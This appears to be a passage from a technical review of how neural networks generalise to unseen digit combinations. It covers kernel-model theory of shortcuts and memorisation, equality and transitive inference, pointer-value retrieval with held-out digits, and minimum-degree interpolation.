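A correlation in the training data can do more damage than a leak, because it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Lippl and Stachenfeld show this with a task they call context dependence, which resembles a small pointer task. In digit form, the first of three digits is the context. If it is 0, the answer depends on the second digit, and if it is 1, on the third. The second and third digits run from 0 to 5, and the answer is category A if the relevant digit is 0 to 2 and category B if it is 3 to 5. There are 72 possible inputs.

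The held-out combinations all have a second digit in B and a third digit in A. Three versions of the training set, called CD-1, CD-2 and CD-3, differ in how many of these combinations they leave out. The paper gives the last column's values for CD-2 and CD-3, and the other numbers follow from counting.

| Version | Held-out pairs of second and third digit | Training combinations | Training combinations that the context alone predicts |
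|---|---|---|---|
| CD-1 | 1 of 36 | 70 | 51% |
| CD-2 | 4 of 36 | 64 | 56% |
| CD-3 | 9 of 36 | 54 | 67% |

In the full set of 72 combinations, the context alone does not help predict the answer, because each context has 18 answers in A and 18 in B. CD-3 removes nine B answers from context 0 and nine A answers from context 1. The rule "A for context 0, B for context 1" is then right on 36 of the 54 training combinations but wrong on every held-out combination, where the correct answer is B for context 0 and A for context 1.

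By Theorem 4.2, a kernel model can represent the intended rule in all three versions. The context has appeared in training with every second digit and every third digit, so the model has a score for each of these pairs. It only needs to score the context with the second digit when the context is 0, and with the third digit when the context is 1. The model fails on CD-3 because it finds a different solution.

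Lippl and Stachenfeld fitted kernel models across the whole range of possible saliences. On each version, a model got either 100% or 0% of the held-out combinations right. On CD-3, a model succeeded only if its features encoded pairs of components strongly relative to single ones. The models that failed had put large weights on the context alone and on complete three-digit combinations. They used the context to get two thirds of the training data right and memorised the exceptions. Memorised exceptions don't help with new combinations, so the models were left with only the context shortcut. On CD-1 and CD-2, where the context predicts little, a much wider range of models succeeded.

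Salience depends on design choices that might seem minor, such as the number of layers and the type of unit. As a random network gets deeper, its features at first encode pairs more strongly, but with still more layers the complete combination becomes dominant. Two teams using different networks could therefore train on the same digits and reach opposite conclusions about whether networks generalise compositionally. Lippl and Stachenfeld suggest this is one reason researchers disagree about the value of representations that encode each component separately.

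Their smallest example uses two digits. Suppose the label depends on the left-hand digit alone, with +1 for 0 and −1 for 1, and the training set is (0,0) and (1,0). With $S = 0.4$, the output for (1,1) is about −0.67, which has the correct sign but falls short of −1. Adding (0,1) with its correct label, +1, makes the model worse on (1,1). The output shrinks to −0.47 because the two pairs share a right-hand 1 but have opposite labels. The right-hand digit now predicts two of the three training labels, and the model partly relies on it. The size of the output is $2S^2/(1-2S^2)$, as in the hand-worked leak, so the two failures are not sharply distinct.

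### Experiments with images

To test the theory on ordinary networks, Lippl and Stachenfeld replaced the abstract components with images. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST digits. They also trained residual networks, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, and Vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, on CIFAR-10 photographs of ten categories of objects. Each image had its own input channels, and the images either overlapped exactly or were shifted apart by some number of pixels. They trained every layer of all three types of network in the usual way.

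In the addition task, each category stood for a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the network had to output the sum as a number. A picture of a 3 might stand for −2. The values were reassigned at random for each of the ten repetitions of an experiment as a precaution, because some handwritten digits look more alike than others, while the theory assumes that all are equally similar. Each training set consisted of complete rows and columns of the nine-by-nine grid of value pairs. The convolutional networks trained on seven sets, ranging from only the row and column of 0 to the rows and columns of four values, with 20,000 samples each. The other two designs used three of these sets, with 40,000 samples.

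The networks' average predictions on new pairs lay close to a straight line when plotted against the correct sums, but the line was too flat, as a leak would produce. By itself this is weak evidence of a leak, because a network that is unsure for any reason may predict values closer to the average. A more specific prediction is that the line should get steeper as the digits move apart, because a small convolutional filter covers both digits when they overlap, which should produce features that respond to pairs. Measurements inside the networks confirmed that overlapping digits lowered $S$. The line did get steeper with distance, though only slightly for Vision Transformers. In the convolutional networks, accuracy on new images of familiar pairs did not change systematically with distance, so overlapping digits were not simply harder to read.

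The other prediction was that more rows and columns would also make the line steeper, and they did. As predicted, it mostly made no difference whether the new values lay inside or outside the training range. The exception was the sets with four values, where the line was flatter for the set that required extrapolation. Convolutional networks with more fully connected layers also generalised worse.

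For the context-dependence tasks, the convolutional networks used 30,000 training samples and the other two designs used 40,000. All three designs did better than chance on the held-out combinations of CD-1 and CD-2 and worse than chance on CD-3. As with the reversed pairs, scores below chance suggest that the networks learned a specific wrong rule. When the digits overlapped, the convolutional networks did worse on CD-1 and CD-2 but rose to the chance level of about 50% on CD-3. The context also had less influence on their answers there, so the shortcut had weakened, but the networks still hadn't learned the intended rule.

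Lippl and Stachenfeld also checked whether the networks were adding up scores. They averaged each network's output over all images of the same digits and fitted it with one score for every digit and combination present in training. The fit was very good, explaining more than 95% of the variance for most convolutional networks on context dependence. This gives the theory only limited support, because the intended rule in both tasks is conjunction-wise additive, and a network that had learned either task perfectly would fit just as well. Lippl and Stachenfeld limit their claim to tasks of this kind.

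*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* provides independent support for the role of mixing. Its networks add the values of three images. One design computes a number from each image separately and sums the three, so it can only follow an additive rule. Two others also process the images separately but combine the resulting features with a small trained network. The fourth mixes the images from the first layer. In one test, the training data included ten handwritten characters from another collection, each with a value from 0 to 9 and shown once. The test inputs combined two of these characters. The three designs that process images separately had test losses between 0.14 and 0.18, while the one that mixes them had a test loss of 22.97. All four had training losses close to zero.

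Memorisation helped here, as it had with the rare 9s. When a strong penalty on large weights kept the networks from memorising the rare characters, the test loss of the purely additive design rose from 0.18 to 2.87. A memorised value for a single character is useful in any sum that contains that character. The leak comes from memorising answers for whole pairs, which don't help with any other pair.

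### Networks that learn their own features

The theorem assumes that training never changes the features, which was false for the convolutional networks in the addition experiments. Their salience, calculated from a kernel that approximates how each network learns, changed substantially during training. A higher salience at the start still tended to go with a steeper line, but the results did not match the formula for $m$. Lippl and Stachenfeld therefore claim that the theory predicts the direction of several effects but not their size.

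They examined the difference more closely in fully connected ReLU networks that started from very small weights and so learned their own features. When the training set contained only the row and column of 0, these networks also produced sums that were too small. When it contained the rows and columns of −4 and 4, they were exactly right on every new pair, whereas the kernel formula at $S = 0.4$ gives only 80% of the correct sum. With −2 and 2, they were exactly right within that range but not beyond it. Feature learning therefore removed the leak in some cases, but accuracy again depended on whether a new pair required interpolation or extrapolation.

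Feature learning did not remove the shortcut. On context dependence, the feature-learning networks generalised on CD-1 and CD-2 but failed on CD-3, and the scores fitted to their outputs showed that they relied on the context. They also remained perfectly conjunction-wise additive. They departed most clearly from the theorem on equality, where they generalised to new pairs and kernel models could not. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar contrast, in which lazy networks needed far more training data to tell "same" from "different".

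*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks that must both learn a general rule and memorise individual facts. With fixed features, the two goals compete. In experiments on a version of CIFAR-10, learned features improved performance on the rule, and a simple readout could still recover the facts. The paper leaves open how training produces such features and which parts of a network's design are responsible. If the result also holds for digit tasks, a network could memorise its training pairs without the shortfall that the kernel formula predicts.

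The assumption that all digits are equally similar matters less for the additive form than for the detailed predictions. Lippl and Stachenfeld gave each component and combination a random code, so some were more alike than others by chance. Individual models could then be far from additive, but the average over 100 random codes was additive, as they had proved. They also tested 1,800 networks that other researchers had trained to represent simple shapes. The outputs were again largely additive on average, but salience no longer predicted the size of the errors. The theory is therefore better at predicting the kind of rule a single network trained on real handwriting will follow than at predicting any particular answer.

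*A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* applies kernel theory to training sets that follow a ranking with one exception. As in the earlier theory, the output for a new pair depends on one score per item, and training pairs get an extra pair-specific term. Both theories assume fixed features. In the paper's experiments, language models fine-tuned on such rankings made some of the systematic errors the theory predicts.

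*A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) examines when during training a network starts to get new combinations right, which neither kernel analysis describes. It studies deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear units. Such a network learns separate components of the training data, each at a speed that depends on how strongly it appears in the data. The paper argues that these dynamics could explain why some networks keep failing on new combinations, some improve gradually and others succeed suddenly, even when they have learned similar facts. If so, changing how the training examples are organised and presented could change the outcome.

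## Order and equality between digits

Subtracting the left digit from the right is an additive rule, so a network that only adds up digit scores can get unseen comparisons correct without a separate mechanism for comparison. In effect, it assigns each digit a position on a number line and uses the sign of the difference between the two positions.

### Why equality does not fit

"Are the two digits the same?" looks just as simple, but no additive rule can answer it. As the previous section showed, the total for two pairs stays the same under an additive rule when they exchange their right-hand digits, so

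$$f(1,1) + f(2,2) = f(1,2) + f(2,1).$$

Suppose the rule answers "same" whenever the sum is above some threshold. Both equal pairs would have to be above the threshold and both unequal pairs below it, so the equal pairs would have the larger total. But the equation shows that the two totals are the same, so no threshold works. This argument applies to any two digits. A similar argument shows that the rule can't detect whether the right-hand digit is the next one up, because the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) have the same total as (1, 3) and (2, 2).

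An additive rule can still score fairly well on equality. Of the 100 ordered pairs, 90 are unequal, so always answering "different" scores 90%, and the best additive rule scores 91%. If equal and unequal pairs each make up half of the test, an additive rule can score at most 75%. The rule "same, unless the right-hand digit is smaller" reaches this limit by getting every equal pair and half of the unequal ones right. A network could therefore score 75% on a balanced test without detecting equality.

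The proof assumes a single threshold. A network that answers "same" when the difference is close to zero uses two thresholds, one on each side of zero, so a number line is enough for equality as well. *Neural Status Registers* (Faber and Wattenhofer, 2020) describes a network component that uses a similar approach. The component subtracts one number from another and computes two values from the result, one for its sign and one for whether it is zero.

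Faber and Wattenhofer trained this component and a small standard network on all 400 ordered pairs of integers from −10 to 9. On "larger than", the standard network was perfect in training and on numbers around 100, but fell to chance on numbers around 100,000. On equality, it answered "different" every time, which scored 95% in training, where only 20 pairs were equal, and 50% on balanced tests. The special component scored about 93% on the same tests. They show that the standard network could have represented equality with suitable weights, and attribute its failure to the unbalanced labels and a harder optimisation problem. Equality can therefore be hard to learn even for a network that isn't limited to adding scores.

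### Inferring an order from neighbouring digits

An ordering is transitive if A is above C whenever A is above B and B is above C. Psychologists test whether people and animals use this property by teaching them only neighbouring pairs and then asking about distant ones, a task called transitive inference. With digits, the training set would be the nine neighbouring pairs, from 0 and 1 to 8 and 9, each in both orders. The other 72 ordered pairs of different digits would be new.

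A learner that gives each digit a rank $r$ passes this test by arithmetic alone. For 3 and 7,

$$r(7) - r(3) = [r(4)-r(3)] + [r(5)-r(4)] + [r(6)-r(5)] + [r(7)-r(6)].$$

Training makes every bracket positive, so the sum is positive too. According to Geerts, Liu and colleagues (*Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, 2025), Lippl, Kay and colleagues (*A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, 2024) showed why a learner would end up with ranks. The preference for small weights favours one consistent ranking over a separate memorised answer for each pair.

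The memorisation leak from the previous section makes these answers weaker but doesn't reverse them. This can be calculated for a kernel model that must output 1 for each ascending pair of neighbours and −1 for each descending one. Let $a_i$ be the coefficient of the pair $i-1$ then $i$, and $-a_i$ that of the reversed pair. An exact fit requires

$$\delta_1(2a_i - a_{i-1} - a_{i+1}) + \delta_{12}\,a_i = 1 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 9, \qquad a_0 = a_{10} = 0.$$

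The first term is the gap between the two digits on the model's number line, and the second is the pair-specific term. The solution for the gaps is

$$g_i = \frac{\cosh(\mu(i-5))}{\cosh(5\mu)}, \qquad \cosh\mu = 1 + \frac{\delta_{12}}{2\delta_1}.$$

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, is always positive, so every gap is positive and the model gets every unseen comparison right. With a pair's share of 0.15, the value for a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the gap is 0.56 between 0 and 1 but only 0.11 between 4 and 5. The model's output is 2.49 for 0 then 9 but only 0.23 for 4 then 6, so a little noise could change the second answer but not the first.

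These numbers match three patterns that Geerts and colleagues list from studies of people and animals. Performance is better when the two items are farther apart in the ranking (the symbolic distance effect), when the pair includes an item from either end of the ranking, and, in some studies, when the pair was used in training.

A number line cannot represent a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, because each item would have to rank above the next and the last above the first. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* studies rankings with an exception that creates such a cycle. For example, suppose the training data for the digits 1 to 9 also includes the false statement that 4 is larger than 6. A purely additive learner gives 4, 5 and 6 the same rank, so it makes errors inside the cycle but still orders the other digits correctly. A learner with some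 pair-specific features can memorise the false statement. Whether it then gets new comparisons across the cycle right, such as 2 with 8, depends on its features and on how strongly training penalises large weights. Without the false statement, success depends much less on the features.

### Transitive equivalence

Equivalence is also transitive, so if A belongs with B and B with C, then A belongs with C. In the version of the task that Lippl and Stachenfeld describe, six items fall into two hidden groups, and the learner must decide whether two items are in the same group. If A and B are in one group and D and E are in the other, the equality argument applies again, because a kernel model's outputs on new pairs satisfy $f(A,B) + f(D,E) = f(A,E) + f(D,B)$.

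Lippl and Stachenfeld found that kernel models given random codes for the items performed at chance on average. None of the networks trained to represent simple shapes generalised systematically either. This evidence comes from abstract items and shapes, not digit images. The limit applies to learners with fixed features, since the feature-learning networks in the previous section did generalise on equality.

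A model can do worse than chance at recognising identical digits in pairs it has not seen. In one example, a kernel model gives two digit pairs a similarity of 1 if they are the same pair, 0.425 if they match in one position and 0 otherwise. It is trained on every pair except 7 then 7, with targets of 1 for "same" and −1 for "different". The model fits all 99 training pairs exactly but outputs −1.19 for 7 then 7, which is more negative than the −1 it outputs for unequal training pairs. It fails because every training pair containing a 7 is labelled "different", and nothing in the encoding connects a 7 on the left with a 7 on the right. A test that held out only unequal pairs would miss this failure, because "different" would be the right answer for all of them.

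### Transformers and transitive inference

Transformers can also infer an order from pairs of neighbouring items, at least when the order stays fixed throughout training. Geerts and colleagues ranked seven images of handwritten characters and trained a two-layer transformer only on pairs that were adjacent in the ranking. The model did better than chance on pairs at every distance in the ranking, and did better on pairs that were further apart.

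The result changed when each input contained a new ranking, given as a list of labelled neighbouring pairs. The transformer could no longer store the ranking in its weights and instead learned to find the queried pair in the list and copy its label. This worked for neighbouring pairs but did not produce transitive inference for distant ones. The same design learned to infer the order of distant pairs when training included them too. It also made transitive inferences after training on linear regression problems, which the paper attributes to the additive structure of those problems.

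Even the copying transformer did better than chance on distant pairs that included an item from either end. A network can order these pairs without transitivity, because an end item is always the larger or always the smaller one. With digits, a network could learn that 0 is always smaller and 9 is always larger, and guess on all other pairs. Of the 72 unseen ordered pairs, 30 contain a 0 or a 9, so this partial rule would score about 71%. Researchers should therefore report the other 42 pairs separately.

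Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from rankings of 10, 15 or 20 tokens and looked for a number line in their internal representations. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost at once, while accuracy on distant pairs rose later, as the tokens' representations moved towards a single line. With 15 tokens, position on the line had a correlation of 0.96 with true rank. The transformers were also more confident about more distant pairs, even when nearly all their answers were correct.

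Both the line and the accuracy on distant pairs deteriorated with further training. Singh reports results from the point where that accuracy was highest, so he used the test itself to choose the network. This overstates the accuracy someone could get without the test answers. The gaps between items on the line were also wider at both ends. Singh attributes this to end items appearing in fewer comparisons, but his own proof covers such a training set and gives equal gaps. The pair-specific term in the kernel calculation does produce wider gaps at the ends, but nobody has shown that it is the cause in these transformers.

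Singh also examined the digits 0 to 9 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, an already trained language model. The main direction of variation separated 0 from the other digits, and the second correlated with rank at about 0.81. Sizes and months had their own directions, nearly at right angles to the one for digits, so the model doesn't seem to use one general representation of order. These are correlations, and Singh did not test whether moving a digit along the rank direction would change the model's answers.

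### Comparing and sorting digit images

Faber and Wattenhofer also trained networks to compare MNIST images using only labels for whether the first digit was larger. A convolutional network computed a probability $p_k$ for each digit $k$ and combined them into one number, $\sum_k k\,p_k$. A second component, either their own or a standard network, then compared the numbers for the two images. The two versions performed about equally well, but both were less accurate than a network trained directly on digit labels. Faber and Wattenhofer had expected the lower accuracy, because the label for a 4 changes with the digit beside it.

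The test used new handwriting, so it shows that a network can learn to read digits from comparisons alone. It provides very little evidence about whether the network can order pairs of digits it never saw compared in training. Each training batch consisted of all pairs among 50 images, and a random batch of that size contains all ten digits about 95% of the time. The training data would therefore include practically every ordered pair of digits, and a network that had stored an answer for each pair could pass. Even a test with held-out pairs could not show that this network learned a number line on its own, because its designers built one in by having the network turn each image into a single number.

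Sorting requires many comparisons at once. In *Made to Order*, Yang, Xie and Zisserman (2024) trained a transformer to put images of four-digit numbers, made from MNIST digits, in ascending order. With 16 images, it got the whole order right 72.2% of the time and 91.2% of individual positions right. A pointer network, which selects the items one after another, got the whole order right 68.9% of the time. When the researchers tested the same two networks on only five images, the transformer scored 92.9% and the pointer network 1.1%, a difference that could hardly have been predicted from their scores at the familiar length of 16.

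Nearly every test sequence was a new combination because there are so many ways to choose 16 numbers. But the researchers don't mention withholding any orderings or positions, so digits could appear in all the same places in training and testing. The transformer's score could also come from a partial rule. If digits are equally common in every position, no two of the 16 numbers share the same first three digits in about 89% of sequences. A network that ignored the last digit of every number could therefore sort more sequences correctly than the transformer did.

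When two images in a sorting task show the same number, either order is correct, so a test that accepts only one would count some correct answers as errors. Min and Gomes (2026), in *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching*, point out that common methods for learning to sort commit to a single order in such cases. They train a network to generate different valid orders from different random starting points, and report that on visual sorting and other tasks it produces them in close to the right proportions.

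### A relation or a number line

When a network gets unseen comparisons right, it may have learned what "larger" means, or it may have learned only a number line. For single digits, accuracy cannot distinguish these, because a number line with the digits in the right order gives the correct answer for every pair. There are therefore no conflict cases, and the number line isn't a partial rule by this report's definition. The difference matters only if someone takes success on comparison as evidence of a more general ability to reason about relations.

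In *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a test that distinguishes reading ranks off a line from reasoning step by step. If ranks are read off a line, accuracy should rise with the distance between items, because distant items are easier to tell apart. Accuracy should fall with distance under step-by-step reasoning, since a longer chain of inferences has more steps that can go wrong.

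Transformers and 40 people each showed both patterns. They learned one ranking of seven items through practice, and their accuracy on those items rose with the distance between the items compared. On new items whose order was shown only as a list of neighbouring pairs, accuracy fell with distance, and the transformers needed more reasoning steps for more distant pairs. The researchers had trained the transformers to reason in steps, so that part of the result is unsurprising. Large language models without this training showed both patterns in 15 of 18 cases, with facts such as country populations as the familiar rankings. Interventions on the transformers also indicated that the two strategies rely on different mechanisms, one on the arrangement of internal representations and the other on selective attention.

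The distance test should leave out pairs with a 0 or a 9 and pairs from the training set, because they can be easier for reasons other than distance. If accuracy is near 100%, the test has to use the network's confidence instead. A result in which distance has no effect fits neither strategy and might come from a network that identifies both digits and looks up the answer. When Geerts and colleagues trained their transformer on distant pairs as well as neighbours, with a new ranking in each input, it made the right inferences but showed no distance effect. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* also reports networks that generalised perfectly but had learned different internal solutions, which predicted different behaviour.

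Reversing the order of the digits creates cases, absent from ordinary comparison, where a learned number line and the stated relation give different answers. If the input states that 9 is now the smallest digit and 0 the largest, a network that relies on its old number line will answer wrongly. Russin and colleagues tested this on transformers that had often seen one particular ranking. When the networks had to answer immediately, they mostly followed the familiar ranking, and their accuracy under the reversed one was below chance for all pairs except neighbours. These immediate answers therefore came from a number line. With enough reasoning steps, the same networks switched to the new order, so they could also reason from the stated relation.

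## Digits missing from certain positions in training

In Pointer Value Retrieval, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, one digit determines which other position holds the answer. The network therefore has to work out where to look, whereas in a comparison task it reads the same two positions every time. Zhang and colleagues left gaps in the training data for two versions of Pointer Value Retrieval. The networks did worse than guessing when certain digits were missing from certain positions, but when certain sequences of digits were missing, the networks that trained successfully made no errors.

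### The two-by-two image task

In the image blocks described earlier, the top-left digit is the pointer. Suppose the pointer is 5 and the other digits are 8 (top right), 2 (bottom left) and 6 (bottom right). Pointers from 4 to 6 select the bottom-left digit, so the answer is 2.

For the held-out test, Zhang and colleagues removed three or four digits from each position in the training data, then tested only on blocks with those digits in those positions.

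| Position | Pointers that select it | Digits there in training | Digits there in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top right | 0 to 3 | 0 and 4 to 9 | 1 to 3 |
| Bottom left | 4 to 6 | 0 to 3 and 7 to 9 | 4 to 6 |
| Bottom right | 7 to 9 | 1 to 6 | 0 and 7 to 9 |

The pointer took all ten values in both sets. Of the 10,000 possible combinations of digits, 2,940 could occur in training and 360 in the held-out test. The other 6,700 mixed familiar and held-out digits and belonged to neither set.

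The networks were VGG11 and ResNet18, two standard convolutional designs for recognising images. Each was trained for ten passes through the data, with every digit shifted slightly at random within its quarter of the block. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but their accuracy on the held-out blocks settled below the 10% that random guessing would give.

### Why the networks did worse than guessing

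In a held-out block, the three digits besides the pointer always differ, so a network that read them correctly and chose one at random would be right 33% of the time. The trained networks scored lower than this, so misunderstanding the pointer can't fully explain their errors. They must also have been biased against the correct answer.

Zhang and colleagues looked at the logits, the ten raw scores that a network turns into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the logit for label $k$, the probability of that label is

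$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Zhang and colleagues picked three held-out blocks with a pointer of 0, so the answer was the top-right digit, which was 1, 2 or 3 in each block. A network trained without gaps identified all three correctly. The network trained with gaps gave very low logits to 1, 2 and 3. In its training data, a pointer of 0 never appeared with any of those answers, and they conclude that the network had learned this negative correlation.

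The usual training objective encourages exactly that. For an example with correct label $y$, the cross-entropy loss changes with each logit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_k} = p_k - [k = y],$$

where the bracket is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. When the pointer is 0, label 1 is never correct, so the rate is always positive and each training step pushes $z_1$ down on such blocks. Nothing ever pushes it back up. A network that already copies the right digit can still lower its loss a little by learning which answers the pointer rules out.

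Labels 1 to 3 were each the answer in about 9% of training blocks, compared with about 11% for each label from 4 to 6. They were missing only when the pointer was 0 to 3. The network could therefore rule out three or four of the ten labels from the pointer alone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a true pattern in the training data, although it isn't part of the intended rule.

Another possible explanation is that the network never learned to carry a 1 from the top right to the output, because it never saw a 1 there. The experiment can't separate this from a learned link between pointers and answers, because pointers 0 to 3 always select the top-right position. A better test would allow 1, 2 and 3 at the top right in training, but only when the pointer selects a different position. If the networks still failed, the learned link would be the more likely cause. The logit evidence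 is also limited to three blocks in the main text and some more in an appendix.

### Held-out sequences in a window of digits

The second experiment used rows of eleven number tokens and a harder rule. The pointer selects a window of one digit and the $m$ digits after it, and the answer is the last digit of their sum. With $m = 2$ and a pointer of 3, the window covers the fifth, sixth and seventh positions. If these contain 6, 1 and 8, the sum is 15 and the answer is 5.

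Multilayer perceptrons perfectly fitted training sets of every size from about a hundred to about a million examples, but their accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed near chance until the training set was large enough, and then rose sharply. For $m = 3$, they needed about ten million examples. Even a network with a perfect score on the ordinary test set could have memorised the answer for every combination of pointer and window. There are $10^{m+2}$ such combinations, or 10,000 for $m = 2$, so a training set of 300,000 examples covers each one about 30 times.

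To rule out memorisation, Zhang and colleagues kept the sequence $(0, 1, \dots, m)$ out of the selected window during training and tested only on windows that contained it. They then held out more and more orderings of the same digits, up to all $(m+1)!$ of them. Networks that trained successfully scored 100% on the held-out windows, even when every ordering was held out.

This result leaves out some runs. For $m = 3$, training was often unstable, and Zhang and colleagues discarded runs with a training accuracy below 60%. They also excluded "slow learners", which took longer to fit the training data and then generalised poorly. A comparison of internal representations suggested that slow learners had found a different solution from fast ones. Some slow learners in the paper's other experiments reached 100% training accuracy, so the 60% cut-off alone would not have excluded them. If poor generalisation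 was part of the reason for excluding a run, the perfect score is partly a result of selection. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many runs they excluded, so the experiment shows that these networks can fill such a gap, but not how often they do.

The outcomes most likely differ because the second design never removes a digit from a position. With $m = 2$ and all six orderings of 0, 1 and 2 held out, each of these digits still appears in every place in the window, with many other neighbours. The answer to all six held-out windows is 3, which is also the answer to 94 of the remaining 994 windows. Training therefore includes 3 as an answer for every pointer and does not teach the network to rule it out.

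The two experiments also differ in other ways. The image experiment used convolutional networks, and the window experiment used tokens. One rule copies a digit, while the other adds several. The image experiment excluded about 71% of all combinations from training, whereas the window experiment excluded 0.6% of the windows for $m = 2$. Zhang and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time.

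### A scene without 7s in one corner

A later experiment compared both kinds of gap with the same type of network. Frady, Kent and colleagues (2023), in *Learning and generalization of compositional descriptions of visual scenes*, generated pictures of one to three MNIST digits, each in one of seven colours and one of nine locations. This gave 630 possible combinations of digit, colour and location for each object. A multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers learned to turn each picture into a list of 1,000 numbers that encoded the digit, colour and location of every object. A second, untrained network decoded the list.

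The perceptron worked well on new combinations of objects. About a third of the two-digit combinations in the test had also appeared in training, and it did about equally well on these and on the new ones. It could also describe scenes with four digits, although its training scenes had at most three.

Frady and colleagues then removed every scene with a 7 at the bottom right from the training data. This affected only 7 of the 630 ways a digit can appear, one for each colour. The network had seen 7s everywhere else and other digits at the bottom right, but in the test it never reported a 7 there. It usually reported a 9 instead, and sometimes a 2, 3 or 4.

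This supports the position-based explanation, since new combinations of familiar objects caused little trouble, while one digit missing from one position caused complete failure. But part of the failure may come from the output code, which gives a 7 at the bottom right a code almost unrelated to that of a 7 anywhere else. Training gave the network no information about what the missing code should be. Frady and colleagues point out that the code leads the network to treat each combination of properties as unique.

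They also expected a convolutional network to recognise the 7 in its new place, because its filters respond to a shape wherever it appears. That would probably help in their task. Convolutional networks failed the pointer task, though, even though they could presumably recognise a 1 at the top right. Recognising the digit was not enough, because the networks also had to connect it to an answer that training had ruled out for that pointer.

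Newer work suggests general reasons for such failures. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that training tends to merge the internal representations of different inputs, so unfamiliar inputs get outputs that already occurred in training. A 7 that becomes a 9 fits this description. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) discusses a similar error in language, where networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made mistakes when it was the object. The paper suggests, as a hypothesis for future work, that networks may form compositional representations only for the pairings of word and role they have seen. None of these studies tested this hypothesis on digits.

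### The minimum-degree account

A theory for inputs with only two possible values predicts which rule a network will learn when part of the data is missing. If the values are coded as −1 and +1 and the target is $x_1x_2$, the target is +1 when the inputs are equal and −1 when they differ. This is the equality question from the previous section with only two digits. If $x_1$ is +1 in every training example, $x_1x_2$ always equals $x_2$, so a network that outputs $x_2$ gets a perfect training score. When $x_1$ is −1, the correct answer is $-x_2$, so the same network gets every example wrong.

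Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, an extended version of work from 2023, explain why a network would choose $x_2$. Every function of such inputs is a weighted sum of products,

$$f(x) = \sum_{T} c_T \prod_{i \in T} x_i,$$

where $T$ is a set of positions and $c_T$ is its weight. The degree of a product is the number of inputs it multiplies, so $x_2$ has degree 1 and $x_1x_2$ has degree 2. Many functions can fit the same incomplete training data. The minimum-degree interpolator is the one that puts as little weight as possible on the products of the highest degree, then on those of the next degree down, and so on. There is always exactly one such function.

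The prediction also covers gaps in which no input is constant. Suppose training includes every pair except $(-1,-1)$. The function $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ gives the right answer on the other three pairs and has degree 1, so it replaces $x_1x_2$. On the missing pair it gives −3 instead of the correct +1. This additive rule fails in the same way as the kernel model in the previous section that classified 7 and 7 as different.

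Minimum-degree rules don't always do worse than chance. Take the majority vote of three inputs, and leave out all cases in which the first two are both −1. The minimum-degree interpolator is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - x_1x_3 - x_2x_3).$$

In the missing cases, this equals $2x_3 - 1$. The majority in these cases is always −1, so the sign is right when $x_3$ is −1 and wrong when it is +1. The network therefore scores 50% on them, which looks like guessing even though it follows a definite rule.

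The same can happen in a pointer task. *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with four inputs. The pointer is $x_1$. When it is +1, the answer is $x_2x_3$, and when it is −1, the answer is $x_3x_4$. If $x_2$ is +1 throughout training, the predicted rule replaces $x_2x_3$ with $x_3$. When $x_2$ is −1 in the test, this rule is wrong on every input where the pointer is +1 and right on every input where it is −1. The average is again 50%, so a designer should report the accuracy for each pointer value separately.

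Unlike both of Zhang and colleagues' designs, this kind of gap fixes one position at a single value. Its advantage is that the size of the error is easy to calculate. Abbe and colleagues (2022) show that this size depends on the influence of the fixed input, which is the probability that changing the input changes the correct answer. In their experiments, the errors of multilayer perceptrons and transformers matched the prediction quite closely.

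The pointer example also shows that "simple" can mean different things. An earlier section described shortcuts as rules with shorter descriptions than the intended rule. Here, the intended rule has the shorter description, because it multiplies two neighbouring inputs for either pointer value. The learned rule copies one input for one pointer value and multiplies two for the other. When both rules are written as weighted sums of products, the learned rule puts less weight on products of three inputs than the intended rule does, but it is less symmetric. The 2022 paper suggests that a learner that preferred rules with short descriptions might do better on this task.

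### Conditions and exceptions

The main theorem concerns random feature models, which are networks that keep their random starting weights in the first layer and train only the output weights. It requires a very large number of random features, a target that depends on only a few of many inputs, and an activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) that can express products of all the relevant degrees. Training must also use squared error and start from output weights of zero. Under these conditions, learning a product of degree $k$ with $d$ inputs requires weights whose squares add up to the order of $d^k$. As with kernel models, training favours small weights, so the model learns products of lower degree when those fit the training data.

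Abbe and colleagues also proved versions of this result for two kinds of linear network that start from very small weights, but only for a linear target and one fixed input. The evidence for transformers is experimental. In tests with 15 inputs and three different targets, transformers learned functions that were, on average over ten runs, very close to the minimum-degree interpolator.

There are several exceptions to the preference for the minimum-degree rule. Random feature models with ReLU units have a weaker preference and, for example, don't favour degree 3 over degree 4. Multilayer perceptrons learned mixtures of the minimum-degree rule and the intended one, and large learning rates could increase the intended rule's share.

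The number of irrelevant inputs can also affect which rule a network learns. When the target was the product of four inputs and one of them was fixed, a transformer almost recovered the full product if there were no other inputs. When the researchers added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the lower-degree rule instead. A network could therefore behave differently on a digit task where every digit matters than on one with many irrelevant digits.

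The type of attention can also change the result. Some transformers use a causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Abbe and colleagues trained such transformers on the product of two inputs, with one fixed at +1. If $x_i$ is the fixed input, the learned function has the form

$$(1-\alpha)\,x_j + \alpha\,x_ix_j.$$

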